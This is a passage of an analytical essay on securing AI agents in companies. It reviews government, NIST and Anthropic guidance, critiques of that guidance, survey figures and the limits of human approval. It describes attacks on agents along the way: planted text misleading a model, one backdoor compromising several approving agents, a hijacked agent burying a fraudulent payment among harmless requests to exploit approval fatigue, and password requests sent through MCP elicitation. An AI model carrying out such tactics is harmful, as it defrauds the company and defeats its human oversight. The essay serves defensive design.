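Most of the technical advice matches the designs in earlier sections. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want organisations to give each agent its own cryptographic identity and refuse access to any agent that isn't in a registry of known agents. Credentials should expire when the job is done. A central policy decision point should check every request while the agent is running. Agents must not change their own privileges, and any authority they delegate must have an expiry time and a record of who granted it.

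The agencies advise companies to keep a list of approved tools and versions and to deny agents write access to the logs. That restriction would have protected the evidence in the firewall scenario. They also recommend giving agents little access and autonomy at first, expanding both in phases, and being ready to revoke them after a failure.

Two of the recommendations are weaker than the rest. The first is that agents should consider how far they can trust a data source when making decisions. This leaves the judgement to the model, and planted text may already have misled it. The second is that several agents should approve moderate-risk actions, and that a person should also approve high-risk ones. The agencies don't say that the approving agents should run on different models. If they all run on the same one, a single backdoor could affect all of them.

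### Containment before efficiency

The document closes by advising organisations to assume agents may behave unexpectedly and to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains" until security practices and standards mature. Companies mostly buy agents for efficiency, so following this advice means giving up some of the benefit they wanted.

In purchasing, the company could hold each day's payments until the next morning. A payment that someone questions overnight would never reach the bank. Payments would be slower, and the company might miss a few early-payment discounts, but it wouldn't have to recognise every fraud within seconds. The same reasoning supports the delayed deletions that Railway introduced after the PocketOS incident.

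Reversing an agent's actions can't undo a theft, so the company depends on containment in that case. It has to keep bank details away from any agent that can send email, or restrict the addresses that agent can write to.

### NIST's unanswered questions

The agencies recommend strong agent identities but do not settle how to build them. NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which builds example systems from commercial products, took up that problem in February 2026. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) is a concept paper for a possible project. It consists mainly of questions for the public about identification, authentication, authorisation, audit logs and prompt injection.

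Several of the questions concern problems that no system in the earlier sections fully solves:

- How can a company define least privilege for an agent when it can't fully predict what the agent will need to do?
- If an agent combines data from several sources, how sensitive is the result, and may the user see it?
- How can an agent prove its authority for one particular action, or convey what it intends to do?
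- How can a log tie an agent's action to the person who authorised it?

Besides MCP, OAuth and SPIFFE, Booth and colleagues name three standards that might help. OpenID Connect lets one service identify a user who has logged in through another. SCIM automatically creates, updates and removes accounts across many systems, which would be useful for retiring an agent. Next Generation Access Control (NGAC) represents permissions as a graph of users, objects and their attributes, and can change the policy in response to events. The project would also draw on NIST's zero-trust document.

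The first version would cover agents inside companies, where the owner has more control. It would leave out external agents from untrusted sources, so it wouldn't address a supplier's agent that hides instructions in a conversation. It would also exclude RAG systems, although contamination can spread through document collections.

The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the notice for a talk Galluzzo is due to give in November. The notice still describes the project as "planned", and the project's web page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, lists its status as "Soliciting Comments". (The page now uses "SI", for super intelligence, where the paper used "AI".) The centre has published a summary of the comments, but the page lists even a draft project description as a future step. The practice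 guide expected from the project is further off, so companies that deploy agents now have to do so without it.

### Anthropic's guide

Anthropic published its own advice on 27 May 2026. It sells models and agents, including the coding agent Claude Code, so it has an interest in persuading security managers that they can deploy agents safely. Anthropic's *Zero Trust for AI agents* (2026) describes a guide with three levels of protection and eight phases of implementation, from identity and access to sandboxes and memory safeguards. The levels let a company match its controls to its maturity and appetite for risk. Pomerium, which sells access controls, praises the guide in *Understanding Anthropic's Zero Trust for AI Agents Guide* (2026) for separating the minimum controls from those for the highest-stakes environments.

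The guide and the government document agree on much of the engineering, including cryptographic identities and permissions for each task. They differ more in attitude. The agencies tell organisations to stay with low-risk tasks, whereas Clinton (2026), Anthropic's deputy security chief, warns in *Zero risk isn't the job* that refusing requests for agents leads to "shadow adoption", in which employees connect agents without telling anyone and the security team has no data about them. The concern is reasonable, but it also suits Anthropic's commercial interests because the company sells agents.

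The most detailed criticism comes from *Zero Trust, Zero Citations*, an essay by someone who has written about zero trust for more than a decade. The essay rates the guide's security content as competent but objects that the guide has no named authors or references and attaches product tips for Claude Code to long-established practices. It also says the guide gets facts wrong by tracing zero trust to a 1994 doctoral thesis, skipping the Jericho Forum and Kindervag, and giving all US federal agencies a single 2027 deadline that never existed.

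The essay does praise one idea in the guide, a design test of whether a control makes an attack impossible or just tedious. A tedious obstacle may discourage a person, but software can keep trying. The essay notes, however, that attackers also pay for the computing their agents use.

By this test, a bank tool that pays only accounts on file makes a payment to any other account impossible unless someone tampers with the list or the tool. A filter for planted instructions only makes the attack tedious, and so does human approval if the fraudster can keep submitting invoices until a tired manager accepts one.

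### Are the existing principles enough?

According to both the government agencies and the essay, agents need no separate security strategy. The agencies want companies to manage AI within their existing security frameworks. The essay argues that a sound strategy absorbs new technology. It treats "least agency", which limits how freely an agent acts as well as what it can reach, as an extension of least privilege.

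NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post that draws on public comments about the concept paper, takes much the same view. It attributes many current weaknesses to old mistakes, such as shared passwords and long-lived keys, and points to newer standards that build on OAuth. Rich Authorization Requests let a program specify the permission it needs in more detail than a broad label like "payments" allows. Transaction Tokens carry information about the original authorisation along a chain of people and agents, so that authority can narrow as it passes down.

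Others think the foundation itself is inadequate. Aegis Labs (2026) told NIST that identity systems designed for people and service accounts don't extend cleanly to agents, which need their own category and authorisation model. Respondents to a separate NIST request on agent security took a middle position, agreeing that NIST's digital identity guidelines are the right foundation but are incomplete for agents, according to Technology Policy Institute's summary, *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026).

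A more specific objection is that a system can verify an agent and its permissions without establishing whether an action belongs to the current task. *Anthropic's Zero Trust Agents* makes this criticism of Anthropic's guide. A reader similarly commented on NIST's post that an agent can switch tools, delegate and find another route to its goal, with valid permission at every step, until nobody knows whether it is still doing what the user authorised.

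This problem grows with several agents, because actions that are each permitted can cause harm together. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners accept that risks often come from interactions between components, and that checking each component separately is not enough. They recommend System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a method from safety engineering. Its users start with a loss they want to prevent, such as paying a thief, and work out which commands could cause it and under what conditions. In purchasing, for example, the command "pay" could cause that loss if the supplier's account has changed since anyone last verified it.

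Some of this dispute is about what "zero trust" means. NIST's 2020 definition already allows a policy to consider past behaviour, so the principles don't prevent a decision point from considering what other agents have done. The objection is much stronger against the systems companies buy, which often evaluate one request from one agent at a time. NGAC's event-driven policies could in principle enforce limits like those Muruaga proposes on combined actions. But someone would still have to identify the dangerous combinations first, and giving agents more precise identities wouldn't reveal them.

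### What companies report

The survey of 1,253 professionals that Raconteur attributed to Netskope comes from the *AI Risk and Readiness Report* (2026). The research firm Cybersecurity Insiders produced the report with support from Netskope, which sells the kind of real-time controls that the report recommends.

The respondents worked in security and IT and answered in early 2026. About seven in ten came from organisations with at least 2,500 employees, so the results say little about small companies. The report gives a margin of error of 2.77 percentage points, which is what the usual formula gives for a random sample of this size:

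1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,253) ≈ 2.77%

However, the report mentions only "stratified sampling" and doesn't explain how respondents were recruited. If people worried about AI were more likely to respond, the true error could be much larger.

| Question | Answer |
| --- | --- |
| Where can AI tools or agents make changes? | Collaboration tools 53%, email 40%, customer data 27%, code repositories 25%, identity systems 8% |
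| Does AI security follow zero-trust principles? | Fully 21%, in part 41% |
| Can current zero-trust controls secure non-human identities? | No, 65% |
| Does the organisation have a policy for MCP? | Yes, 8% |
| Did an AI tool cause an operational problem in the past year? | Minor 29%, significant 8% |

The answers on identity systems are perhaps the most alarming. An agent that can change an identity system may be able to create accounts or give itself more privileges, which would defeat most of the other controls. The two answers about zero trust also suggest that many companies have adopted its principles for AI without controls that work on agents.

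Some of the report's conclusions go beyond its data. It says that 91% of organisations discover what an agent did only after the action, but that figure includes the 24% that can block some actions in advance. It also suggests that bans lead to unauthorised use, because 10% of respondents prohibit agents and 23% report unauthorised use. These were alternative answers to the same question, so the 23% are not the organisations with bans. The survey shows that unauthorised use is common, but it doesn't support Clinton's claim that refusal causes it.

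Sponsored research is common in this field. Zenity, which sells security for agents, paid for a Cloud Security Alliance survey of 445 professionals in late 2025 and helped write the questions. Usage data do not rely on self-reporting, but the companies that publish them still have a commercial interest. Netskope's *Beyond Shadow AI* (2026) reports that MCP traffic grew fourfold in ten weeks, which is hard to reconcile with careful, phased adoption.

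### Six thousand approvals an hour

For risky actions, the agencies, NIST and Anthropic all give human approval some role. Its limit is a matter of arithmetic. Suppose a company runs 50 agents and each makes two consequential requests a minute. That is

50 × 2 × 60 = 6,000 requests an hour

If a person needs 30 seconds to review each request, an hour's requests would take 50 hours. The company would need 50 reviewers, one for each agent, working without breaks. In practice it would need more, because requests arrive unevenly and a team with no spare time never clears a backlog. An agent that stopped for every answer would also spend the whole minute waiting, which removes most of the reason for having it.

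With five reviewers instead of 50, each request gets three seconds, so a reviewer can click a button but hardly has time to read an account number.

Reviewers may not read carefully even with 30 seconds per request. If one request in 10,000 is harmful, a reviewer who handles 120 an hour would see a harmful one about every 83 hours, or once in two working weeks, after approving thousands of harmless ones. NIST calls approval fatigue "consent fatigue" and compares it to a known attack on logins, in which criminals send a person repeated authentication prompts until the person accepts one. The comparison is persuasive, but NIST gives no measurements of how quickly people stop reading agents' requests.

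It also suggests a way to attack the approval process. A hijacked agent could send the finance manager dozens of harmless requests late on a Friday and put the fraudulent payment among them. Limiting how many requests an agent may make would help, and a sudden rise in requests should be enough to pause the agent.

The agencies acknowledge that agents can outpace human monitoring, but they also recommend mandatory approval for "decision-making steps". Requiring approval for every decision an agent makes would produce the flood of approval requests in this example.

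### Which actions should wait

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say that the system's designers or operators, never the agent itself, should decide which actions need approval. They advise judging each action by its impact, its likelihood and whether anyone can reverse it. Their examples are system resets, outgoing network connections, and the deletion of critical records or logs. Cybersecurity Insiders would add new accounts, permission changes and data transfers to outsiders.

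Most of these are rare in normal work, which makes them suitable for human review. Outgoing connections are the exception. If each one needed approval, the intake agent couldn't send an email without a person, so it makes more sense to require approval only for new destinations.

In the purchasing system, a payment should wait for a person's approval if it goes to a new account or exceeds the amount on the order. Any change to the supplier file or to an agent's permissions should also wait for approval. Software can approve a routine payment that matches an order and an account on file, and it can refuse outright anything the company would never allow.

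Even good rules leave people a lot of work at this scale. If software settles 99% of the 6,000 hourly requests, people must handle the other 60. Each might take a five-minute call to a supplier, which would keep five people busy. At 99.9%, six requests would remain, or half an hour's work for one person. A company that can't reach a rate like that should run fewer agents or give them less consequential work.

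Another option is to approve a plan in advance. NIST mentions "flight plans", which AI companies are developing to reduce interruptions. The finance manager could approve a list of invoices, amounts and accounts once, and the bank tool would accept only payments on that list. This works only if software outside the model enforces the list, and the manager could miss a fraudulent entry in a long list, just as in a long series of requests.

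The request should come from ordinary software that shows the facts, such as the old and new account numbers side by side, because planted text can shape an explanation written by the agent. NIST also warns that someone could ask for a password by misusing elicitation, an MCP feature that lets an agent ask a person for more information during a task. If the manager doesn't answer, the payment should stay on hold, however urgent the agent says it is.
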